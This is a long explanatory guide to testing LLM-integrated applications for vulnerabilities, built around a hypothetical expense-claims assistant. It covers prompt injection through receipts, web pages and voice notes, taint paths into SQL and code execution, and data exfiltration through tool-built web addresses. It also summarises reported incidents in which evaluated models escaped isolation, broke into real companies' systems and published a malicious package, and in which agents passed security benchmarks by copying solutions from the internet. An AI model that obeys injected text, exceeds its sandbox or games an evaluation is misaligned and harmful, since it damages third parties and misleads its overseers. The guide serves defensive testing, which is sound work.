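# Finding vulnerabilities in LLM-integrated applications by code audit, fuzzing, red-teaming and multi-modal testing

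## What an LLM-integrated application is and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and returns text. Many current models also accept images or sound. An LLM-integrated application is software that sends input to such a model and shows, stores or acts on the output. Examples include customer-service chats, coding assistants and programs that summarise incoming email. Some of these applications, called agents, give the model tools, which are ordinary functions such as a web search or a database query, and let it choose which to call and with what arguments.

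Like other software, these applications have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker read data, change data or run commands without permission. Many are familiar from web security. Others exist because the model receives its instructions and the text it should process in the same input, and an outsider may have written part of that input. Testers look for both kinds by reading the code, running the application on large numbers of inputs, attacking it as an adversary would, and testing how it handles images, sound and documents.

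### One request, from question to answer

As a hypothetical example, a company has an LLM assistant for expense claims. Employees type questions to it, send it photos of receipts and record voice notes. It has one tool that queries the company's claims database and another that fetches web pages, such as a hotel's price list. The assistant is an agent because the model picks the tool and supplies the arguments.

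Suppose an employee asks how much she has claimed for rides with a certain taxi firm. The request then takes this course:

1. The question reaches the program through a web interface, along with any photo or voice note. Software may first turn speech or a photographed receipt into text, or the program may pass the recording or image straight to a model that accepts it.
2. The program fills in a prompt template, which is the developer's fixed text with placeholders for content that arrives at run time. The fixed part describes the assistant's job, lists the tools and prescribes a format for the reply.
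3. The model receives the assembled prompt and returns text. Here the text names the query tool and gives the taxi firm's name as the argument.
4. An output parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the tool's name and the argument from that text.
5. The program calls the tool, and the tool queries the database.
6. The result goes to the employee, or back into the model's input so that the model can word an answer or request another tool call.

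*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) describes nearly the same sequence for a much smaller job. A user asks for the sum of one and one, the template requires a reply in a structured format, the model replies with the name of a calculator tool and the sum to compute, and the program runs the calculator. In both examples, the model returns text and the code around it turns that text into an action, so the model never opens a database or network connection itself.

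Untrusted data enters in more places than the text box. The typed question, the photo and the voice note come in at step 1, while the fetched web page and the database rows come in at step 6, when a tool's result goes back to the model. The rows can contain untrusted text even though they look like the company's own data, because the merchant's name in a row may come from a receipt that somebody photographed three weeks ago. According to Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, injected text that gets into long-term memory or a document store affects every later session that reads from it.

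The program acts at step 5, when it sends queries and web requests, and also when it displays the answer. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by the training company HackerDNA, some clients automatically load any image whose address appears in the model's answer, so displaying the answer can send data to an outside server.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes the model act against the developer's intent. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the application's input field. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in something the model reads, such as a web page, a document, an email or a support ticket.

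An employee who types a message meant to get a colleague's claims out of the expense assistant is attempting direct injection. The injection is indirect if the assistant fetches a hotel's web page that contains instructions for any model that processes it. The user is then usually the victim, because the assistant follows a stranger's instructions with the user's access rights. The distinction depends on how the instructions reach the model, not on who wrote them, so an employee who doctors her own receipt photo is also injecting indirectly. Voice notes are harder to classify because one can contain both the user's own question and outside content, such as a recorded announcement in the background.

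Injected text need not be perceptible to people. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, counts any content that the model parses. An earlier edition of the entry, OWASP's *LLM01*, treats "jailbreaking" as a synonym for direct injection, while many practitioners reserve the word for getting a model to drop its trained refusals. Anyone judging a test report should check which meaning the tester intended.

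The underlying cause is that a model processes all its input text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The template, the employee's question, the wording on a receipt and the earlier conversation are all part of that sequence. In a ReversingLabs article, Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, calls the flaw architectural because "instructions and data share one channel, the context window".

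Parameterised queries are a good solution to a similar problem in databases. The program sends the command and the values separately, and the database never executes a value as part of the command. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends such mechanisms because they automatically enforce the separation between data and code. Respan reports from OWASP's 2026 edition that there is no clean equivalent for models.

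Developers label the parts of a prompt, and model companies train their models to give the developer's text priority over the rest. This helps, but the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and no code enforces the priority. It is a tendency learned in training, which may hold for thousands of inputs and fail on the next one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that the boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output may reach.

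### Source, sink and taint

Long before LLMs, security researchers used the terms "source" and "sink" to describe how outside data moves through a program. A source is a point where untrusted data enters. A sink is a sensitive operation that the data may reach, such as a database query, a shell command or a web request. Untrusted data, and anything the program computes from it, is tainted until a check clears it. If untrusted data reaches a sink without adequate checking, the program has a taint-style vulnerability.

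To answer the taxi question, the query tool builds a command in SQL, the language that most business databases use. If the developer was careless, the tool pastes the merchant's name from the model's reply directly into the fixed text of the command. Normally the model returns a plain name, but text on a receipt photo could cause it to return a "name" that contains SQL syntax, and the database would then execute part of that name as a command. MITRE's *CWE-89* defines this flaw, SQL injection, as building a command from externally influenced input without neutralising the special elements that could change it. In the expense assistant, the receipt photo is the source, the database query is the sink, and the path between them runs through the model.

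People can misjudge that part of the path because the merchant's name came from the company's own model rather than a text box on a web form, so it looks like internal data. Liu and colleagues trace taint-style flaws in agents to this over-reliance on model output. A safer working rule is to treat model output as tainted if any part of the prompt that produced it was tainted.

A parameterised query is a complete remedy when the application only pastes a value into a SQL command. It does much less when the model writes the whole command, as in some data-analysis assistants, because the attacker then influences the command itself. In that case, protection has to come from elsewhere, mainly from restricting which tables and rows the database account can read and whether it can write.

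Liu and colleagues also document a real vulnerability, since patched, in a popular open-source agent. The agent offered the model three tools, one of which was a document search with permission checks. An attacker could send a single web request, worded as an ordinary search, that led the model to select this tool and copy a particular string into its argument. The tool looked for a keyword in the argument, split the string, and passed the remainder to a Python function that ran it as code on the server. Running the agent in an isolated container would have limited the damage, but the attacker could still have stolen the key the agent uses to pay for its model, or deleted users' data from a database the agent could access.

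### Three kinds of flaw, and the OWASP list

Pasting in the merchant's name is an example of unsafe code around the model. A programmer can identify the faulty line and fix it, and the fix works whatever the model returns.

Excessive permissions are harder to spot, because every line of code may work as its author intended. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an agent that recommends purchases from a product database. The agent may need to read one table, but it should not be able to access other tables or to insert, update or delete records. Similarly, the expense assistant needs to read only the claims of the employee who is asking. If its database account can also alter claims or read the payroll, the application has a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. Giving a tool more functions than it needs and allowing irreversible actions without human approval are related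 flaws.

An application can also leak parts of its prompt that users are not supposed to see, such as the template, the tool descriptions and internal policy text. An SC Media article produced with OWASP relays the advice to assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, to keep passwords and access tokens out of it, and never to make it the only control over who may do what.

An attacker can also steer the model's behaviour. This weakness does not come from a faulty line of code or a wrong setting. Further training and filters can make such behaviour rarer, but a tester cannot show that it is gone.

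Serious attacks tend to need more than one of these flaws. OWASP describes a mail assistant that only needs to read messages, but whose developer chose a plugin that can also send them. A malicious email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. If the plugin could not send mail, the model could not use it to forward the information. Fixing one flaw can also stop or limit the receipt attack on the expense assistant. With a parameterised query, the database treats the malicious name as just a merchant name, which matches no record. A read-only account prevents changes to the claims, although the query can still be abused. Better training of the model stops some doctored receipts, but an unknown number would still work.

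HackerDNA recommends a quick check that OWASP took from the software developer Simon Willison, who calls it the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger if it can reach private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The expense assistant meets all three conditions. It has access to the claims database, it processes receipts and web pages, and its page-fetching tool can send data out because the model can put that data in the web address.

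OWASP published the current edition of its list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits the list to hundreds of experts and to research on thousands of real incidents. The list ranks risks by priority, using a practitioner vote and incident data that differ in places. It does not sort them by where the fix belongs, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation, and several categories involve two kinds of flaw.

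| OWASP category, 2026 | How it could appear in the expense assistant | Main kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Text on a receipt changes which tool call the model requests | Steerable behaviour |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | A colleague's bank details turn up in an answer, a log or a tool argument | Permissions or exposed context |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The query tool uses an account that can also alter claims | Permissions |
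| LLM04 Supply Chain | A downloaded model file runs hidden code when the program loads it | Unsafe code; steerable behaviour if the model itself is a tampered copy |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Corrupted training data makes the model misread one merchant's receipts | Steerable behaviour |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | One cheap question sets off dozens of costly model calls | Unsafe code (missing limits) |
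| LLM07 Misinformation | The model states a wrong spending limit and an employee relies on it | Model behaviour, often with no attacker involved |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | The assistant reveals its template, which contains a password | Exposed context |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Nothing yet; it would arise if the assistant looked up old claims by similarity of meaning and returned another department's | Permissions or exposed context |
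| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | The program pastes model output into a database query | Unsafe code |

The order is a poor guide to what a tester should skip. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, which HackerDNA attributes to the problem being well understood and directly fixable. The SQL flaw in the expense assistant belongs to that category, and the low rank would not make it less damaging.

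The identifiers also need a year, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, as Respan points out. OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications for risks that arise once a model has tools, memory and downstream effects. The expense assistant has tools, so its testers would need both lists.

### The four testing methods

A static audit examines code, prompt templates and tool descriptions without running the application. The auditor traces the possible paths from sources to sinks and checks what the model can reach and what its prompt contains.

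Fuzzing runs the application on many generated and mutated inputs and uses an oracle (a rule or instrument) to detect whether any of them triggered a flaw. Greybox fuzzing also uses feedback from inside the program, such as how close an input came to a sink, to choose which input to vary next.

In red-team testing, people or programs attack the running application to achieve a goal, such as reading a colleague's claims. They adapt each attempt to the application's earlier responses, including refusals.

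Multi-modal boundary testing focuses on the points where the application converts images, audio or documents and passes them to the model. For the expense assistant, a tester would check whether receipt text that an employee would overlook reaches the model and changes what it does.

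## Setting the scope and a safe place to test

Before testing, the team needs a written scope and a copy of the application that it can attack without hurting anyone. To write the scope, the team makes an inventory, names the attackers, states the harms that matter and chooses a level of access. The inventory, attackers and harms make up the threat model.

### Inventory, attackers and harms

The inventory lists every input channel, data store, tool and permission. The expense assistant has five input channels, counting the web pages and database rows that its tools return. Its data stores include the claims database, saved receipts, conversation history and logs. The tester should check the permissions of the database account and the page-fetching tool on the running system, because a design document may wrongly describe an account as read-only.

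Software that converts files belongs in the inventory too. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, counts document parsers and text recognition as ordinary attack surface. An attacker can use a malformed file to exploit a parser before the model receives any text.

Next, the team lists the attackers and what each one controls. An employee has a valid login and controls the question, the photo and the voice note. A merchant controls only the wording of a receipt, which appears in the photo and in any database row made from it. Whoever runs a hotel's website, or has broken into it, controls the fetched page. Someone at a supplier could tamper with the model itself, but the team may leave that attacker out as long as it says so.

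The expense assistant is worth testing even though only employees can log in, because strangers write the receipts and web pages it reads. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) suggests that internal applications may be less risky than public-facing ones. For indirect injection, however, the AI Exchange chapter ties likelihood to whether an attacker can manipulate the data unnoticed before the application takes it in, and a merchant who prints receipts can do that easily.

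Each harm should be an event that somebody could observe. The team can write an oracle for "the assistant shows an employee a colleague's claim", but "data leakage" is too vague to test.

Security staff should choose the harms together with other departments. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*, a guide from a testing-tool vendor, notes that Air Canada was liable for advice its chatbot gave a customer, which made the chatbot's answers a concern for the legal department too. For the expense assistant, the finance department will know which wrong answers cost money. Some harms will turn out to be tolerable. OWASP advises testers to remove the corresponding attacks from the test set but keep them on file in case the company's risk tolerance changes.

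### Levels of access

With the source code, an auditor can follow data from each input channel to the database and read the templates, tool descriptions and account settings. Reading the code can reveal dangerous paths that no test input triggers, but not how the model will respond to a particular receipt.

An instrumented run uses a working copy of the application that records the assembled prompt, the model's raw reply, each tool call and the SQL that reaches the database. Greybox fuzzing depends on this feedback. The records also help explain failed attacks. If a doctored receipt has no effect, the tester can find out whether the model ignored the text or a filter removed it before it reached the model.

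A tester with access to only the public interface sees what any user sees. The tester can still red-team the application and fuzz it without internal feedback, and the results reasonably indicate what an outsider could achieve in the same time. Real attackers may have much longer than a two-week test, though, and a long run of failures is hard to interpret without records.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* warns that not every LLM integration suits testing from outside. For applications deeply integrated into business processes, OWASP suggests giving testers partial inside knowledge or running an "assumed-breach" test, in which the tester starts with access that an attacker would first have to gain. On the expense assistant, the tester could write tool calls by hand, as though an injection had already succeeded. The AI Exchange chapter recommends much the same check, with crafted calls sent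 directly to the component that enforces access control. If the query tool then returns a colleague's claims, the only protection was in the prompt. This test takes little effort, and its result does not depend on variation in the model's output.

Testers who have read the template will probably succeed more often than a stranger would. Attackers may still find the same flaws, because some employees know the template and developers should assume that it will leak. The test report should state the level of access next to each result.

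Even with access to the company's source code, a tester may not have access to the model. Devansh points out in *AI pentest scoping playbook* that a company that uses a model through an outside provider's interface might not control it. The tester can then observe the model's replies but cannot inspect the model.

### The coverage table

A coverage table has the input channels as rows and the harms as columns. Each cell lists the methods that will test whether that channel can lead to that harm. The plan below is for a hypothetical team with two weeks, the source code and an instrumented copy of the expense assistant.

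| Input channel | Employee sees a colleague's claims | Claims altered or deleted | Claims data sent outside the company | Runaway model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | Static audit; red-team testing | Static audit; fuzzing | Red-team testing | Fuzzing |
| Receipt photo | Static audit; multi-modal boundary testing | Static audit; multi-modal boundary testing | Multi-modal boundary testing | Untested |
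| Voice note | Static audit | Static audit | Untested | Untested |
| Fetched web page | Static audit; red-team testing | Static audit | Red-team testing | Untested |
| Database rows | Static audit | Static audit; fuzzing | Untested | Untested |

Static audit appears in every cell of the columns for seeing and altering claims because both harms go through the query tool. An auditor can read that tool's code and account settings once and learn, for every channel, whether it limits results to the employee who is asking and whether it can change records. A cell that contains only "static audit" is still thinly covered. In the voice-note row, for example, nobody will have checked whether a recording can steer the model into misusing the tool.

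Six of the twenty cells have no method, and the final report has to list them as untested. The AI Exchange chapter says that "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety". OWASP also tells teams to define minimum coverage in advance and to state which layers they tested, how deeply and with how many inputs. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether "multi-modal boundary testing" covered a few receipts or thousands of them.

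Few teams can fill every cell, so they should test where the risk is highest. The cost column is mostly empty here, which is reasonable if the company has a spending cap with its model provider. The empty cell for voice notes and data sent outside is harder to justify, because a recording can contain a stranger's words and the page-fetching tool can send data out. With two more days, the team should start there. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list also counts attacks hidden in images or audio as prompt injection, so a team that tests only typed text has not covered all of LLM01.

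### Making sure the test reaches the application

A test can produce results that look valid even when most of its requests never reach the application. Suppose a tester sends 500 malicious requests overnight and none of them extracts a colleague's claim. The login session expires after the fortieth request, so the other 460 return only the login page. The test script searches each of those pages for claims data, finds none and records 460 failed attacks.

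*LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026), an article for the security company TrustedSec, lists maintaining sessions, obtaining access tokens and detecting expiry among the usual problems of testing. Walton adds that testers who format their messages incorrectly may find they were not testing the layer they intended. For instance, a web server might reject a malformed message before it reaches the model, and a poorly written script would record the rejection as a successful defence.

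A subtler mistake is to test the bare model by sending attacks straight to the provider's interface, using the same model as the application but without its template, filters or tools. The results can overstate the risk, because more attacks may succeed without the company's filter, or understate it, because no attack can reach the database without the query tool. OWASP's AI Exchange chapter tells testers to test through the system's own interface, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

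For indirect injection, the malicious text must also reach the model by the route it would take in a real attack. A doctored receipt should be uploaded as a photo through the form, since pasting its text into the prompt would skip the conversion step. Sometimes the team has to build a special test interface for this. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor, in which OWASP warns against those who examine only model output and ignore tool calls and workflow actions.

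A few quick checks catch most of these errors. Before the attacks begin, and again after every fifty or so, the script can send a harmless question whose answer exists only in the test database, such as the total of an invented claim, and stop the run if the answer is wrong. The tester can also put a unique string in each input to an instrumented copy of the application and look for it in the assembled prompt. It also helps to plant one known flaw and confirm that the script reports it.

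OWASP also advises testers to confirm that each control works in normal use before they attack it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the attack defeated the control or the control never worked.

### Isolation and permission

The test copy should match production in everything that affects the result, but contain nothing that the company would mind losing. These aims sometimes conflict, so the team should record every difference between the copy and production.

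Invented claims are safer than real ones because the prompts go to the model provider and may remain in logs. If the team needs a copy of production data for realism, it should replace the names and bank details first. Dummy credentials should work only in the test environment and carry the same permissions as the production ones. An account with fewer permissions would hide the excessive ones the test is meant to find.

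A successful attack could use the page-fetching tool to contact a stranger's server, so the team can block all outgoing traffic except to the model provider and to a local server with copies of hotel pages. Invented hotels should have web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, because an ordinary made-up name may belong to a real business. The team should then check the block by trying to reach the open internet from inside the test environment, including through the assistant's own tools.

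Automated tests can also run up large bills. *Lab Setup and Environmental Safety*, a chapter of an online practitioners' handbook, describes a researcher who spent $2,500 in 15 minutes because an evaluation script kept retrying. The chapter gives no source for the story, but the mechanism is plausible. A hard spending limit set at the provider is safer than one in the script, because the script itself may be faulty.

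The stop procedure specifies who may halt the test, what triggers a halt and how to carry it out, for instance by revoking keys and cutting the network connection while preserving the logs. Triggers should include contact with any system outside the scope and the appearance of real personal data.

The company that owns the assistant can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on other people's. The team should check the terms of the model provider, the cloud host and any outside transcription service, and get written permission for any testing those terms do not already allow. *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, from the same handbook, classes actions outside the agreed scope as unauthorised access, which can lead to prosecution under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

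Isolation can fail even at a company that tests AI systems constantly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports on a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The runs tested the models' cyber capability rather than applications. Each model was told to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

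The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website's domain, and the model broke into the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

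The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic concluded that checking every network path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thought the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

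The models in these runs were told to attack and lacked some of the safeguards of released versions, so the incidents do not indicate how often an expense assistant would cause similar damage. They do show that testers cannot rely on a written assurance of isolation without trying the connection themselves.

### What OWASP, NIST and MITRE ask for at this stage

The guidance from these bodies is voluntary, and the documents serve different purposes. Those from NIST, the US standards institute, deal with the scope of a test, and the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* calls three of them the ultimate references on the subject. According to OWASP, NIST's profile for generative AI urges teams to consider the phase of the system's life cycle, the source of the risk, and whether the risk concerns the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. Teams should also identify the risks they will explore,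 which can include social harms, such as bias, that many security tests leave out. These categories help a company decide what kind of test to commission, but the tester still has to identify the specific inputs, such as voice notes, to add to the table.

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and teams mainly use it as a vocabulary. *Threat modeling*, a set of course slides, explains its three levels: a tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is a way to reach it, and a procedure is how that technique works in one particular system. For example, *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* lists the ATLAS technique "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" under tool use. The expense assistant's testers would have to write the procedure themselves, such as a receipt that makes the model put claims data in a web address. Testers can use ATLAS to check a list of attacks for omissions,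 but it does not show which attacks matter to a given company.

OWASP gives the most detailed instructions for preparing a test. Its *AI Testing Guide* starts with threat modelling, followed by 32 tests of the application, model, infrastructure and data. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases, with planning, reconnaissance and attack-surface mapping all before exploitation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes the mapping phase as identifying every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then applying known threat taxonomies to those points to produce a test plan. The coverage table does the same on a small scale. The AI Exchange chapter adds a requirement to report what was not tested.

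A company can use all of this guidance without running a separate exercise for each body. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and MITRE ATLAS, so the team can keep one coverage table and look up the labels its auditors or customers ask for.

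## Deciding what counts as a successful attack and how many runs to make

After each run, an oracle decides whether the attack worked. It can record a success that never happened (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). The team also has to choose how many times to repeat each attack, because the same input can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

### Four kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Example for the expense assistant | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Flaws it suits |
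|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed effect | A test server receives a request containing an invented claim number | Something other than the attack caused the effect | The effect happens where nobody is looking | Commands, database changes, outgoing data |
| Planted secret | An invented colleague's bank account number appears in an answer | The secret arrived by a permitted route | The model rewords or splits the secret | Leaks of data, templates or passwords |
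| Fixed text rule | The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | A useless answer also lacks the phrase | A harmful answer opens with an apology | Output with an exact, predictable form |
| Human or LLM judge | A reader decides whether advice about a spending limit was wrong | Harmless text looks harmful | The harm is subtle or disguised | Harms that depend on meaning |

An observed effect is usually the best evidence, because nobody has to interpret the model's wording. For instance, to test whether a receipt can lead to command execution, a tester can have the command create an empty file with a random name, then look for that file. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, similarly counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task, such as running a program from an untrusted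 address or sending a user's cloud files to a stranger.

The effect to look for depends on the sink, so *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate oracle for each type of sink. Each run should have its own file name or web address. A unique address lets the tester find the right log and check what sent the request, since a link preview or security scanner may also contact the test server.

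An attack can fail even when the model follows the injected text. For example, the model may send a malicious query that the database rejects because the account is read-only. The tester should record both that the attack failed and that the model followed the injected text, because somebody may later give that account more permissions.

A planted secret works well for detecting leaks if it is random and exists in only one place. The tester should search for it in tool arguments and outgoing requests as well as in answers. A plain search will still miss an account number that the model spells out in words.

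Finding the secret also does not prove how it was obtained. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, discuss tests that agents passed by unintended means. One example is Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises that an agent solves by submitting a hidden string. CAISI read the transcripts and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet, and one in which o3 had.

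Fixed text rules take little compute and always classify the same text the same way. Testers have often used them to detect refusals, but the rules do this badly. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes how early jailbreak studies counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a stock refusal phrase.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried a rule of this kind in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. The rule counted 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model as successes, while an LLM judge counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

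A human or an LLM must judge harms that depend on what the output means. People are slow and sometimes disagree. An LLM judge is faster, but it reads text that an attacker has influenced. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompt injections caused LLM judges to give favourable verdicts.

### Measured error rates of scanners and LLM judges

garak is a widely used open-source scanner that sends a model prepared attacks and scores the responses, mostly with fixed rules. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and scored the same responses again with an LLM judge. In 22 categories, the two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses. Across those 22, garak's own evaluators were right 72% of the time and the LLM judge 89%.

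These figures are approximate because the reference labels came from another LLM, which agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 samples. The differences between attack categories are more useful than the averages. Garak's rule was right only 2% of the time for attacks that try to make a model support false claims. For attacks that try to make a model repeat text from its training data, the rule was right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the LLM judge, presumably because comparing strings suits that task.

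A team therefore does not need to replace every evaluator. Erez and colleagues raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% by replacing the few worst evaluators, which added $0.15 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing all of them added $5.25 and gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing 17.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman and others, 2024) compared scanners and found that garak's evaluators had an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, an open-source tool that used LLMs as judges, had the most reliable evaluators. The comparison is now two years old, so a team that uses PyRIT should measure the error rate of the judge it has configured.

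Studies of LLM judges disagree widely about their accuracy. Mu compared six methods of judging jailbreaks on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It was right on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. A simpler judge from JailbreakBench was right on 85.5% of the second set, but about a third of the responses it flagged were actually failed attacks.

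*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, scored between 45% and 58% on unmodified harmful requests, depending on which of two models had answered. The same classifier scored 88.3% on Mu's first set of responses. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of responses. Mu's first set includes plain refusals, which are easy to judge, whereas people in the other study labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. The near-chance results therefore describe hard cases, and an ordinary mix of responses should produce fewer errors. Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer.

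Judges may be more accurate when they can read a record of what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), an LLM judge read the logs, final responses and files from 100 agent runs and agreed with human reviewers on 96 of them. All four errors were false positives, but judges can also produce false negatives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which minor style changes made judges miss substantially more harmful responses.

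Most of this research concerns harmful answers from a model on its own, outside any application. A judge for the expense assistant would answer a narrower question, such as whether a response reveals a colleague's claim, so it might make fewer mistakes. The team would have to check a sample of its own runs by hand to know.

### How many runs to make

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Erez and colleagues note that a provider's systems can introduce some variation even at temperature zero. The same doctored receipt may therefore fail on one upload and work on the next.

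Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds on one run. It fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A single run has a 90% chance of missing a flaw that triggers 10% of the time, and *n* independent runs have a 0.9^*n* chance of all missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, the tester needs 0.9^*n* to be no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.9 gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 runs. A flaw that triggers 1% of the time needs 299 runs.

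The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every run fails. At 95% confidence, the limit after *n* failures is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For 100 runs, it is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of 100-run tests would produce a success. For larger *n*, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the limit.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a flaw that triggers 10% of the time | Highest rate still possible after no successes (95% confidence) |
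|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 29 | 95% | 9.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

Even a 3% success rate gives an attacker who can submit 50 doctored receipts a 78% chance of at least one success. A small number of successes is weak evidence of reliability. Wu and colleagues accept a prompt as stable after it has made the agent complete the intended tool calls five times in a row, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 55%.

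These calculations fail if one run affects the next. An assistant with access to an earlier conversation may be more or less likely to comply with an attack, so the team should restore the same database and conversation history before every run. It should also switch off any cache of model responses, since 100 copies of one stored answer count as only one run.

### Why repeats say little about other prompts

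If one doctored receipt fails in all of a hundred runs, its success rate is probably low, but a receipt with different wording or layout could succeed much more often.

Suppose that half of all possible wordings never work and the other half work 20% of the time, so the average is 10%. A tester who uses a different random wording on each of 29 runs has a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 29 times has only a 50% chance, because half the time the chosen wording never works. When looking for flaws, the team should therefore try many inputs a few times each before repeating any of them many times. Longer series of runs are useful for measuring how often a successful attack works, or for checking a fix.

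CAISI's hijacking tests show the effect of this variation. Its staff tried five malicious tasks on an agent that used a Claude model from October 2024, now long out of date. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25. The average reached only 80% because success rates differed greatly between tasks. A team that puts an average rate into the formula will therefore overestimate the success rate of repeated attacks across its whole test set.

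*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, avoids the problem by scoring each case separately before averaging the results. It runs each case four times and calculates the chance that a random selection of one, two, three or four of those runs would include a success. A case with one success in four runs scores 25% for a selection of one run and 50% for two. A case with no successes scores zero for every selection size, although its true success rate could still be as high as 53%.

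Individual results can also change between runs while the average stays stable. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 agent tests three times, with two tests in each of 30 categories. The overall success rate stayed fairly steady, but the number of successes changed between runs in 14 categories. A company checking for one particular flaw should therefore not rely on a steady overall rate.

Any reported rate must also include the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that anyone can raise a jailbreak's success rate by repeating it and counting each request as broken after a single success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate. It also warns that near-identical attempts are not independent. For the expense assistant, "12 of 40 receipts worked at least once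 in ten uploads, and 21 of 400 uploads worked" would be much more informative than "a 30% success rate".

### Correcting a rate for judge error

Suppose an LLM judge flags 12% of runs as successful attacks. Checked against human labels, the judge flags 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of failures (its specificity). The flagged runs therefore include some false alarms and omit some real successes.

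If θ is the true success rate, then the expected flagged rate is

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, the corrected success rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%. In 1,000 runs, about 82 attacks would actually succeed, and the judge would flag 74 of them. It would also flag 46 of the 918 failures, for a total of 120 flagged runs.

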